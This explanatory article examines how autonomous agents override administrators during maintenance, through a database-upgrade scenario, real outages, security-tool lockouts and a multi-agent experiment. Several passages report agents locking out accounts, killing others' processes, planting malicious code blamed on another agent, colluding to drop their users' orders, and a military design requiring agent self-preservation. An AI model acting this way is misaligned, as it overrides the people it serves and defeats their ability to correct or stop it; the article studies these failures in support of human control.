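# Autonomous agents that override system administrators: blocked maintenance, human override and escalation

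## What administrators and autonomous agents do on the same system

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system administrator in its glossary as someone responsible for installing and maintaining an information system and keeping its security settings adequate. In practice, anyone with authority to change, stop, upgrade or repair a system acts as its administrator, whatever their job title. An autonomous agent is software that observes a system, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules, while others run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write commands.

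Administrators and agents often work on the same machines with overlapping powers, and they come into conflict most easily during maintenance. Maintenance is deliberate work on a system, such as an upgrade, a migration to new machines, a restart or a change of passwords. It can make a healthy system look broken for hours. DoD's *451 System Administrator Career Pathway*, the US Defense Department's description of the job, lists routine reboots, disk checks, data dumps and testing among the duties. Much of this work looks like a fault to software that only checks whether systems are running and free of unusual activity.

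### A database upgrade at midnight

Suppose a company sells rail tickets online and keeps its bookings in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The main copy runs on one machine, the primary. A second machine, the standby, receives every change as it happens and can take over if the primary fails. An autonomous agent monitors both machines. The administrator has planned an upgrade to a new major version for a Saturday night, when few people buy tickets. The steps below follow *pg_upgrade*, the PostgreSQL manual page for the tool that carries existing data over to a new version. The clock times are illustrative.

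| Time | What the administrator does | What monitoring shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23:00 | Backs up the data and installs the new version beside the old one | Disk use climbs |
| 23:40 | Changes the login rules so that the upgrade tool can connect several times | A security file differs from its recorded version |
| 00:00 | Makes sure that the old and new database servers are both down | The database answers nobody and every booking fails |
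| 00:05 | Runs the upgrade tool | Servers start and stop on an unfamiliar port while a powerful account copies masses of files |
| 01:30 | Restores the login rules and starts the new server | The database answers again, with a different version number |
| 01:40 | Runs any repair scripts that the tool generated, then tests | Some tables respond slowly or give wrong results |
| 02:30 | Reopens sales and keeps the old data for now | Normal readings, except for disk use |

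Nearly every entry in the right-hand column would justify an alarm on an ordinary night, but some are precautions. For example, the tool runs its temporary servers on network port 50432 instead of the usual one so that no customer connects by accident.

Restarting the old server may be harmless or destructive, depending on an option the administrator chose earlier. By default, the tool copies the data and leaves the original alone, so the old server can still run. In the faster "link" mode, both versions share the same files. Until the new server starts, the administrator can go back to the old one by renaming at most one file. Once the new server has started and written to the shared files, PostgreSQL's developers warn that the old one is unsafe to use, and the company would have to restore it from backup. An agent that checks only whether the old server is running cannot tell these situations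 apart.

The makers of such agents address this problem with maintenance mode, a declared condition in which an agent suspends some or all of its actions while people work. Patroni's *Pause/Resume mode for the cluster*, part of the documentation for a program that manages groups of PostgreSQL servers, describes major upgrades as times when servers are "started and stopped for reasons unknown to Patroni". NetApp, a storage company, explains in *Place the cluster in maintenance mode* how customers can keep a group of machines from "accidentally reacting to intended changes".

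### The loop every agent runs

An agent repeatedly observes, compares, decides and acts. A thermostat does this with one number, and Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses that example to explain how Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, manages them. An administrator records how the system should be, called the desired state, such as five copies of the ticket website. A program called a controller compares this with the current state and makes or requests changes to correct any difference. When someone deletes a Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs, a controller creates a replacement, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains. It does this whether the Pod failed or an administrator removed it on purpose, because the count is one short in both cases. An administrator who wants four copies has to change the desired state.

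Kubernetes runs many such controllers side by side, each managing one aspect of the system, and one controller can react to a change made by another. Its developers accept that a busy system may never reach a stable state. A single manual change by an administrator can therefore set off several reactions, and switching off one controller may not end them.

Defensive software compares what it observes with the pattern of an attack. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security products, combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines that an attacker appears to control and cuts them off while the suspected attack is still running. By its own measurements, Microsoft has 99% or higher confidence in these containment actions. If that figure means precision, up to one in a hundred cuts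 off a harmless account or machine. The figure also covers production data as a whole, and it could be lower when administrators do unusual things with powerful accounts.

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a more ambitious design that grew out of NATO research. The agent runs on a computer, such as one in a vehicle, and defends it against malicious software when no human expert is in reach. It assesses its surroundings, draws up plans, carries one out and monitors the effects. When time is short, it uses simple condition-action rules instead. Kott calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". It may stop processes, reinstall software or end connections, and he concedes that it might break the computer it defends.

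A language-model agent goes through the same loop, but it compares the system with a goal written in ordinary words. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines which actions it can take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from four other countries co-wrote, gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal. Taken literally, that goal counts every minute of downtime during a planned upgrade as a failure. Unlike a thermostat, a language-model agent with access to the company calendar could find the entry for the upgrade and not interfere. It could also find a way to keep the server running that nobody had thought to forbid.

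### Credentials and privileges

Agents reach a system through accounts. A credential is whatever proves an identity to a computer, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that often works for whoever presents it). A privilege is a right attached to that identity, such as the right to read a file or stop a service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four concepts. Identification establishes which agent this is, authentication checks the proof, authorization determines what the agent may do, and delegation ties the agent to the person it acts for.

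An agent's privileges can be very wide. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a university laboratory whose main agent could run commands, install software and use sudo, which runs a program with an administrator's rights. The laboratory had no explicit policy on installing software or modifying the system.

People widen agents' permissions further for convenience. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an undated post on agents and identity, describes people who give an agent their own password or a long-lived key, or run it under their own account. If an agent restarts the ticket database under the administrator's account, the log will show the administrator as having done it, and colleagues who investigate at 00:10 will look in the wrong place.

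The standard remedy is least privilege, granting each account only the rights that its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call strict adherence to it critical. It would keep an agent that writes sales reports away from the database's controls. It does much less about an agent whose job is to restart a crashed database, because the computer checks the same command against the same permission whether the database crashed or the administrator stopped it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClashBench*, a set of tests for agents that share a machine with other work, that privileges may let an agent end another program but do not show who owns that program or whether anyone has authorised the interruption.

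### Agent override and human override

Agent override occurs when an agent undoes, blocks or pre-empts an administrator's legitimate action. The agent need not be hostile or aware of the override. A controller that restarts the old database at 00:02 has overridden the administrator even though its rules don't mention administrators.

Other mishaps on the same system fall outside the definition. If the machine runs out of memory and the upgrade tool dies, that is a crash, since no agent chose an action. If an agent wipes a table of old advertisements that nobody was working on, it has made a destructive mistake, like the deletion of entire datasets that NIST warns about. The same deletion would be an agent override if the administrator was halfway through migrating that table, so the agent's log alone may not be enough to tell which occurred. If a trainee tries to run the upgrade a week early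 and the system refuses because her account lacks the right, access control has worked as the company intended. The upgrade tool also refuses to proceed when its checks find the old and new versions incompatible, but this is not an override, because the administrator ran the tool with those checks in it and the refusal protects the data.

The word "legitimate" matters here because an intruder with a stolen administrator's password can issue exactly the commands in the table above. A defensive agent that stops the intruder is working as intended.

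Human override occurs when an authorised person's decision takes effect against the agent's own choice. If the administrator orders the agent to leave the old server down, and the agent confirms the order but starts the server again half a minute later, no human override has occurred. Homeland Security Newswire observes that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. In guidance from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for ways to interrupt or halt an agent, review its actions and, where necessary, reverse them.

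### Five forms of conflict

The most familiar conflict is an agent reversing an administrator's change. At midnight the old server stops, and a controller whose desired state includes a running primary starts it again. While paused, Patroni leaves a stopped database stopped and does not promote a standby when no primary is running, which suggests that it would otherwise restart the database or promote a standby. Promotion would be more damaging for the ticket company. Customers would book through the standby from 00:01 while the upgrade carried over the data as it stood at midnight, and by morning there would be two incompatible records of the same night. A smaller reversal could happen at 23:50 if an agent that guards configuration files restored the old login rules and the upgrade tool could no longer connect.

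Agents also stop services and other work that the administrator wants running. While paused, Patroni only warns about a second primary, which suggests that at other times it would demote one that an administrator had promoted on purpose. A language-model agent could also stop an administrator's work if space ran short. Xie and colleagues define a capacity conflict as one where the running task and the new task together need more of a resource than exists. Suppose the disk holds 1,000 gigabytes, the old and new copies of the bookings fill 800, and an agent needs 300 for a sales report. It could finish the report by killing the upgrade and deleting the half-made copy. Xie and colleagues hold that an agent without explicit authorisation should first look for a way to do its task that leaves the other one alone. If it finds none, it should explain the conflict and let the user decide. This is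 a simple case of escalation, which means handing a decision to a human operator with the facts needed to make it. Stopping an upgrade abruptly may also leave the system outside a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without further harm.

An agent can block an upgrade before the work begins. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that is tasked with maximising uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. In the ticket company, such an agent might cancel the scheduled upgrade at ten in the evening. Uptime would stay high, but the company would keep running the old version with any security holes that the new one fixes.

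An agent that tidies up can delete safeguards. The same agencies imagine an update agent that is told to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, because its permissions allow the deletion even when the person asking is outside the privileged IT group. On the night of the upgrade, the safeguards at risk are the 23:00 backup and the old data, which PostgreSQL's procedure keeps until the administrator is satisfied with the result. An agent told to free disk space could find the old data in a large directory that no running program uses and delete it at 01:35, five minutes before the tests that might have shown a need to roll back the upgrade.

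Lockout, the removal of a person's or program's access by disabling accounts, keys or permissions, is the action that most hinders recovery from the others. A powerful account that changes login rules at 23:40 and rewrites masses of files after midnight behaves much like ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data for money. Microsoft's attack disruption can respond by suspending the account, and where a company synchronises its internal directory with Microsoft's cloud directory, it disables the account in both. Microsoft says the security team can undo every automatic action. To do so, someone on the team must be available and have a working account. Microsoft also lets customers exclude particular accounts from automatic containment, but recommends against it because each exclusion weakens the defence.

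The administrator may also be unable to switch off the defensive software for the night, since many such products have self-protection, a feature that prevents even administrators from stopping, changing or removing them. A careful company therefore keeps break-glass access, a separate, audited emergency path for when normal controls fail. Without it, an administrator who loses access to the account at 00:30 is left with both database servers down and the login rules still altered, and can neither finish the upgrade nor cancel it.

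## When automation takes maintenance for a fault or an attack

An agent that works as designed and measures accurately can still undo an administrator's change if nothing in its data shows that the change was intentional. It misclassifies the change as a fault or an attack and applies the matching remedy. More accurate sensors don't help much, because the missing information is the administrator's plan, which may exist only in a calendar, a chat message or somebody's head.

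### Reddit's outage of 11 August 2016

The discussion site Reddit used an autoscaler, a program that starts and terminates servers as demand changes. The autoscaler checked ZooKeeper, where programs share small pieces of status information, to see which servers were healthy. In August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving ZooKeeper to new infrastructure. Its data would be incomplete during the move, so they switched the autoscaler off beforehand.

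BYU SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* is a short case study that quotes Reddit's own explanation of the outage but dates the outage a year too late. The engineers had switched the autoscaler off by changing a configuration setting by hand. A package manager, a program that installs software and maintains its settings, detected the change and reversed it. The autoscaler came back on in the middle of the migration and read ZooKeeper's half-moved data. Within 16 seconds it had terminated many of the servers that ran the website, along with its caching servers.

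Reddit was unavailable for an hour and a half. After engineers got the servers running again, the site stayed slow for about another hour and a half because the replacement caching servers, which hold copies of frequently requested data, started empty.

The Register reported at the time that the engineers had turned off ZooKeeper and that the package manager had switched it back on. That account omits the most instructive part of the case, which is that the engineers had foreseen that one agent would be dangerous during the migration and had disabled it, but a different program turned it back on.

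The package manager was therefore the agent that overrode the administrators, and this led to the autoscaler's destructive mistake. It reversed the switch-off because someone had made the change by hand, which was also the only sign that the change was a human decision. Where software makes nearly all the changes, a manual edit is often a slip or a leftover from an old repair, and reversing it is usually right. The engineers could probably have avoided the outage by recording the switch-off in the configuration that the package manager enforced, much as a Kubernetes administrator has to change the desired state.

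Sixteen seconds is also too short for anyone to notice a problem, find the cause and intervene, so only a decision made in advance could have protected the servers. The engineers had made such a decision, but it did not stay in effect.

### GitHub's 43 seconds

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had a much longer outage in October 2018 that also began with maintenance. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) traces it to the replacement of failing optical network equipment. At 22:52 UTC, the work cut the connection between GitHub's network hub and its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds.

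GitHub kept information about its projects in groups of MySQL databases, each with a primary and several replicas that copied the primary's data. A program called Orchestrator managed the groups and appointed a new primary when one failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran in the main data centre, in a second data centre on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast. They acted only by majority, so that a single isolated copy could not rearrange the databases. When the main data centre lost contact with the other two sites, the copies at those sites formed a majority and began to promote West Coast databases to primaries. Once the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent their new data to those databases.

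By then each coast held data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back. The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. An unwanted promotion during the ticket company's upgrade would split its records in the same way, on a far smaller scale.

Alarms began within two minutes, and by 23:02 engineers had found the databases in an unexpected arrangement. While they worked out how to return the primaries to the East Coast, the West Coast databases accumulated nearly 40 minutes of new data. The engineers decided to keep that data, although many applications could not cope with sending every database request across the country and back. Restoring several terabytes from backup took hours. All the primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, and GitHub declared the service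 healthy at 23:03 that night. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes by GitHub's count, about two thousand times as long as the disconnection. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, though it still had to reconcile a few seconds of writes by hand.

GitHub's engineers concluded that Orchestrator's actions "behaved as configured". Reddit's autoscaler acted on wrong data, whereas Orchestrator correctly detected that the main data centre was out of reach. It could not detect that maintenance was the cause or that the connection would return in under a minute, and it had no record that GitHub's applications could not run with their databases on the other side of the country. This is a weaker example of agent override because no administrator had decided where the primaries should be that night. Orchestrator pre-empted a decision that people would have made within minutes, and an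 engineer who waited one minute would have found that no repair was needed.

GitHub chose to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries across regional boundaries, which works even when a disconnection has nothing to do with maintenance. Its listed fixes did not include a way of notifying Orchestrator of maintenance.

A more recent outage shows what can happen when an agent's desired state is out of date. In May 2025, the security software company SentinelOne was moving its systems to a new cloud architecture. According to its *Update on May 29 Outage*, an old control system was still running, although it no longer held the authoritative network settings. When a new account was created, the old system compared the live network with its own records, found differences and "restored" an empty list of routes, which deleted the connections between parts of the infrastructure. For about six hours,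 customers worldwide could not access the consoles they use to monitor and manage their security, as Security Boulevard's *SentinelOne Outage Leaves Security Teams Hanging for Six Hours* (2025) reported.

SentinelOne blames a flaw in the function that compared configurations, so the control system was not simply working as designed. But even a correct comparison would have been risky. During a migration, the live system is supposed to differ from the old description, and a controller that still enforces that description will treat the migration's changes as faults.

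### Self-protection

Developers of security software, unlike those of autoscalers and failover programs, must assume that someone will try to switch it off. An attacker who has gained administrator's rights on a computer can stop ordinary programs, and security software is an obvious early target. It is therefore usually built to resist being stopped, even by legitimate administrators, until someone turns that protection off separately.

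Trend Micro, another security company, documents a case in which self-protection blocked an upgrade. Its security agent for Windows has a companion program, the Notifier, which displays the agent's status. A fault made the Notifier show the wrong status, but the agent kept protecting the computer. The fault would have been cosmetic, except that an upgrade has to stop the Notifier first. On computers with self-protection enabled, the Notifier could not be stopped and the upgrade failed.

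Trend Micro told administrators to make sure self-protection was off, restart the agent's service manually and try again. It warned that the fault could return whenever another of its components restarted or stopped responding. The company scheduled the permanent fix for its first update of 2026. Because that fix arrives as an upgrade, affected customers have to turn off self-protection temporarily to install it.

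Vendors accept that self-protection sometimes blocks legitimate administrators because wrongly obeying an attacker can do more harm. A blocked upgrade fails visibly and somebody can repair it the same day, whereas an attacker who disables the defence removes it when the company needs it, perhaps without anyone noticing. The program receives the same command in both cases, and verifying that an administrator is genuine is a separate problem. A failed upgrade can also leave security holes open, however, so the difference between the two mistakes shrinks the longer the repair takes.

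### The NATO design for a defender that works alone

The NATO research group behind Kott's cyber-defence agent took this reasoning furthest. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes software that defends a single military vehicle, vessel or drone. The group assumes that enemy malware has already reached at least one computer on board. It also assumes that the enemy is jamming communications, or that the crew must keep radio silence. Experts elsewhere therefore cannot help, and any crew on board will probably lack the skill or the time.

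Under these assumptions, the agent must persist on the machine and resist compromise. It must also conceal itself, because malware that expects such an agent will try to find and destroy it. The design requires "self-preservation and self-defense". The agent may delete or quarantine software without asking, within rules of engagement and only on the computer where it runs.

The group admits, as Kott does in a later chapter, that the agent may break the computer it defends, for instance by corrupting important data. It justifies this risk by arguing that, in war, the damage from a mistaken action must be weighed against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

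Under the design, a person on board or at a distance should be able to observe and direct the agent, change its actions and update its software. But this requirement applies only "when a need arises and circumstances permit", and the group expects remote control to be impossible much of the time.

In one of its examples, a vehicle is parked in camp for routine maintenance, and the technicians connect a maintenance computer that already carries malware. The malware spreads to the vehicle. The agent on the vehicle's management system records file transfers and configuration changes during the work but does not stop them. Later, another agent finds that a configuration file has changed outside a scheduled maintenance period or without authorisation. It calls for diagnostics, and the agents eventually isolate the affected systems and alert the maintenance team.

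The agents in this example have a record of when people are supposed to be working on the system, which Reddit's package manager lacked. The record helps them recognise the attack, but it doesn't help them catch the infection itself, which came in through the technicians' own equipment during the scheduled work. A technician who made an urgent repair outside the schedule, without the right paperwork, would set off the same alarm as the malware.

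### Directability, and the case against intervening

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and CETaS, a similar centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the research on autonomous cyber defence and interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, universities and law. They say that a trustworthy system needs directability, among other properties, which means that human operators can redirect or terminate the system if needed. This requirement is stricter than the NATO group's, which makes human control depend on circumstances, because designers have to arrange the circumstances so that operators can take control when they need to.

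CSET and CETaS propose levels of autonomy that vary with the complexity of an action and the harm an error could do, because an agent that waited for approval of every step would lose its advantage in speed. Their list of risky actions includes temporarily stopping a service and wiping a user's computer, and they point out that human defenders rarely have full freedom to take such steps either. As an example of a badly stated goal, they describe an agent told only to keep malware off all systems, which could succeed by turning all the systems off.

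Kott, who led the NATO work, later argued that human intervention is unlikely to help. He gives the example of a pedestrian stepping in front of a self-driving car, whose passenger has driven little since buying it and must decide whether to grab the controls. The passenger will probably do worse than the car. Kott thinks people are at an even greater disadvantage in cyber defence, because events are shorter and there is more information to process. In his view, supervisors should leave the fast decisions to the agent and deliberately adjust its goals, criteria and constraints, which they can do while it is running.

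The Reddit outage partly supports this argument, because nobody could have acted faster than the autoscaler once it started terminating servers. But the comparison with the car assumes that the agent and the human have the same information and differ only in speed and skill. During maintenance, the administrator has information that the agent lacks, and greater speed can't make up for that. Reddit's engineers had also done roughly what Kott recommends by constraining the agent in advance, calmly and for a good reason, but other software removed the constraint. Such a constraint therefore protects a system only if every program that could remove it has to respect it.

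CSET and CETaS add that people can still make some decisions in time during an attack, because large files take time to copy and even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. Kott himself wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the agent to a remote centre and back, and for preventing the two from interfering with each other when both are active.

The NATO group's exception is hard to justify for an ordinary company. The ticket company's administrator has a working connection that no enemy is jamming. As on the battlefield, an intruder might hold a valid password. That risk is a reason to be careful about whose orders the agent accepts, but it does not justify building an agent that nobody can redirect.

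### Lockouts in 2025 and 2026

Under their strict definition, CSET and CETaS found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use at the time they wrote. Commercial products that respond automatically have since come into everyday use, and most recorded lockouts involve Microsoft products.

The clearest false alarm dates from April 2025 and involved Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of user accounts. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its writer found his own account blocked on a Saturday morning. At 05:01 UTC, a component he had never come across, MACE Credential Revocation, had cancelled his existing sign-ins, and Entra listed his account as having leaked credentials. The component had appeared in his organisation's directory less than a minute earlier.

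According to Microsoft's explanation, which the post reproduces, the company discovered that it was recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. This maintenance "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had used the tokens without permission. The times in its statement don't match the author's log, which places the block a day earlier.

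Only one account in the author's organisation was affected, and he unblocked it by resetting his password. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes administrators in other organisations reporting mass lockouts, including one person with around half a dozen blocked accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* adds that the lockouts also hit people who sign in without a password, which suggests false alarms, since they had no password to leak. None of these reports gives a total, but they show that a vendor's clean-up can set off the vendor's own alarms in other organisations, where administrators neither planned the work nor knew about it.

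In a laboratory experiment, an automatic security response repeatedly interfered with authorised work. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran simulated attacks on eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack-testing tool they used. In early trials, Defender automatically contained the laboratory's user accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tool's actions. Several consecutive runs produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear old alerts and release machines between runs, and they could release a contained user only by hand in Microsoft's portal.

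Defender flagged the tool because it does behave like an attacker, and Defender had no record that the machines' owners had ordered the test. Its inconsistency is more troubling for anyone planning maintenance. In two baseline tests two days apart, with the same configuration and no added rules switched on, the number of automatic containment events rose from 111 to 991. An administrator who rehearses an upgrade without setting off the defences can't be sure of the same result two days later.

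Prinos and Brush also examined a rule against credential theft. The language-model agents they were testing, which chose Defender's rules, had switched it on. They found that the rule fired 55 times, mostly on harmless system activity, and that a standard Windows system process set off 38 of those alarms. Microsoft recommends running every new rule in a mode that only records what the rule would have blocked, watching the false alarms for 30 days and adding exceptions before enforcing it. The automatic response layer, which did most of the blocking in the experiment, is fully automated by default, and customers cannot see how it reaches a particular decision.

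*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examines how much damage such a response can do. In a test network with 18 accounts, Enriquez simulated an attack that Defender classified as an intrusion with high confidence. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and left nobody able to use the domain, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Because the attack was simulated, the test doesn't measure how often false alarms occur, but it shows that an administrator's account had no special protection in that configuration. Enriquez warns that attackers could exploit this to make a company's defences shut the company out.

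He also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which people misread the software's actions. An employee had typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise that these changes were automatic. They took the spreading restrictions for signs of an intruder moving through the network and declared an emergency that drew in the security leadership. The agent had acted correctly, but the analysts had no record of the purpose of its actions.

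Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker greatly. It also said they should exclude particular users or devices where their operations require it. This partly conflicts with Microsoft's documentation, which advises against exclusions. Only a global or security administrator can set up an exclusion, so a company should set up any it needs before an automatic response disables those administrators' accounts.

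The argument for automation remains strong. Robert Enderle, a consultant, told CSO Online that an attacker may already be encrypting files by the time an analyst sees a warning. None of these cases involves an administrator locked out halfway through an upgrade. They show that each condition for such a lockout exists, but not how often the conditions occur together.

### Why most alarms can hit legitimate work

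An accurate detector may still act mostly against the wrong people when intrusions are rare. If a company has 1,000 privileged sessions (periods in which someone works with an administrator's rights) and one is an intrusion, a detector that catches 99% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate sessions would flag about ten legitimate sessions and would probably flag the intrusion.

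The detector will almost certainly catch the intruder, which gives 0.99 genuine alarms on average. It will also raise an alarm on 1% of the other 999 sessions, or 9.99 false alarms. Of about 11 alarms in total, about 10 hit legitimate work. In general, if p is the share of sessions that are intrusions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

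which here comes to 0.99 / 10.98, or 9%. If the agent locks out everyone who triggers an alarm, it locks out ten administrators for each intruder.

The result depends heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others. Each row in the table below changes one thing about the starting case. All figures are illustrative averages for 1,000 sessions.

| Assumption | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share genuine |
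| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| The detector catches every intrusion | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Ten sessions are intrusions | 9.90 | 9.90 | 50% |
| Only one session in 10,000 is an intrusion | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1% |
| 50 legitimate sessions are maintenance, and 20% of those raise a false alarm | 0.99 | 19.49 | 5% |

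Better detection makes little difference, because there is only one intruder to catch. The result depends almost entirely on how rare intrusions are and on the false-alarm rate. Real alert systems can do far worse than the starting case. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them belonged to real attacks. Most such alerts only go to an analyst, however, and an agent that acted on all of them would soon be useless.

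Products that act automatically need to be much more selective. If Microsoft's 99% confidence in its containment actions means that 99 in 100 alarms are genuine, then with one intrusion in 1,000 sessions the false-alarm rate must be about one in 100,000. This is possible, since Microsoft combines signals from many sources and a second check can help. If a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, examined the 11 alarms, about 91% of those it confirmed would be genuine.

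Maintenance breaks the assumption that detectors make errors independently. The ticket company's midnight upgrade causes the altered login rules, the stopped database, the unfamiliar port and the mass copying of files. Four detectors that react to these signs will tend to be wrong together, and their agreement will look like strong evidence of an attack.

The agent may still be right to lock people out in some cases. At ten wrongful lockouts for each intruder, the policy is worthwhile if an intrusion does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongful lockout, assuming that the lockout stops the intrusion completely. A company that fears ransomware can easily believe this when the person locked out is reading a report and loses ten minutes. The NATO group makes the same comparison with larger harms when it appeals to death and destruction. But if maintenance sessions trigger false alarms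 20% of the time and are no more likely than others to be intrusions, they produce about 200 wrongful lockouts for each intruder. Each of these lockouts also does more harm, since it may leave a database down and half upgraded.

Telling the agent about scheduled work can therefore prevent many wrongful lockouts. In the last row of the table, if the agent called a person instead of locking anyone out during the 50 maintenance sessions, wrongful lockouts would fall by about half, from 19.5 to 9.5. The company would lose the automatic response in 5% of its sessions, which would expose it to 5% of intruders if they struck at random. But an intruder who can read the maintenance calendar will aim for those sessions, and in the NATO group's example the malware came in during the scheduled work.

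## Language-model agents that stop services and lock out accounts

Unlike the package manager that undid the precaution at Reddit, a language-model agent can often find out why an engineer changed a setting by reading the calendar, searching the chat or asking somebody. Missing information therefore only partly explains why such agents override administrators. In most recorded cases, the agent was trying to finish a task that a person had given it, and other people's work either was in the way or was not something the agent took into account when choosing its method.

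### How other people's work becomes an obstacle

Suppose a manager at the ticket company, unaware of the upgrade, asks an agent at 00:10 for a sales report by one o'clock. The agent queries the database, gets no response and finds that the server is down. It needs a running database for the report and has permission to start one, so it might do so even though it has not mistaken the upgrade for an attack. Its decision depends on whether it looks for the reason the server is down, and on how much weight it gives to what it finds.

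Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post by the developer of the Claude language models, links this risk to agents' growing ability. Agents keep working until they reach their objective or meet an obstacle that stops them, and newer models work longer partly because they overcome more obstacles by themselves. Instructions also leave most limits unstated. Someone who asks for new shoes expects the buyer to consider size and budget, but an agent may pursue the purchase and ignore both.

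At the ticket company, a weak agent would probably give up and report that the database is down, which is the right result on this night. A stronger agent may work out how to start the server, using the same skill that makes it valuable on other nights, when the server has crashed.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic ran an experiment on this problem after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run used three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). They worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs. A fourth virtual machine held an application's Python backend, the part that runs on a server. Each instance was told to migrate the backend to another language.

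Anthropic gave each instance a different target language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go, and at first the instances had no information about each other. The three instances could not all carry out their orders, because if one deployed a Rust version, another would soon replace it with a TypeScript version. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours.

Every model tested soon concluded that somebody was deliberately impeding its work. This was false, because each supposed saboteur was also carrying out an order. The instances ended one another's programs, sometimes with scripts that did so repeatedly. They also disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious code that appeared to belong to a different agent.

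Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. The right-hand column below applies each outcome to a conflict between an agent and an administrator, a situation the experiment did not test.

| Outcome | What happened among the agents | Equivalent with an administrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | One agent removed the others' access | The agent locks the administrator out |
| Passivity | All but one gave up and took no further part | The agent gives way, or the administrator does |
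| Truce | All agreed on a way to end the conflict | Agent and administrator agree on what happens next |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours | Each keeps undoing the other's changes |

Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable models tested, reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out.

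In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "behaved badly" by running a hidden program in the background.

However, the 98% figure makes the models' behaviour look better than it was, because a run can count as a truce even if a model first locked the others out. In some runs, Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, ended the conflict by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often lock the others out before they resolve the conflict. If an agent disabled an administrator's account at 00:30 and restored it at 02:00, that would count as a truce, but the administrator would have lost most of the night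 set aside for the upgrade. For maintenance, the share of runs with any lockout, however brief, would be a more useful figure.

A truce among agents may also ignore their users' wishes. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest application. In one of them, the Rust instance looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The TypeScript and Go instances lost, conceded and abandoned their orders. If each instance had been working for a different person, two of them would have abandoned their users' orders under an agreement that no person had approved.

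Anthropic suspects the differences between models come partly from whether a model considers what others are trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. Greater skill did not reliably help, because it also let a model take forceful action sooner. Anthropic regards the rest as an open problem, because developers want agents to work without supervision but also to stop and defer when a situation is ambiguous.

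### What carries over to human administrators

No human administrator took part in the experiment, so it cannot show how often an agent would lock one out. Escalation was probably more likely than it would be with a person involved, because all three parties were copies of one model. Anthropic found elsewhere in the same research that copies tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. If one copy tends to retaliate, its target probably does too. A human administrator who found the wrong program running would be more likely to send a message or phone a colleague.

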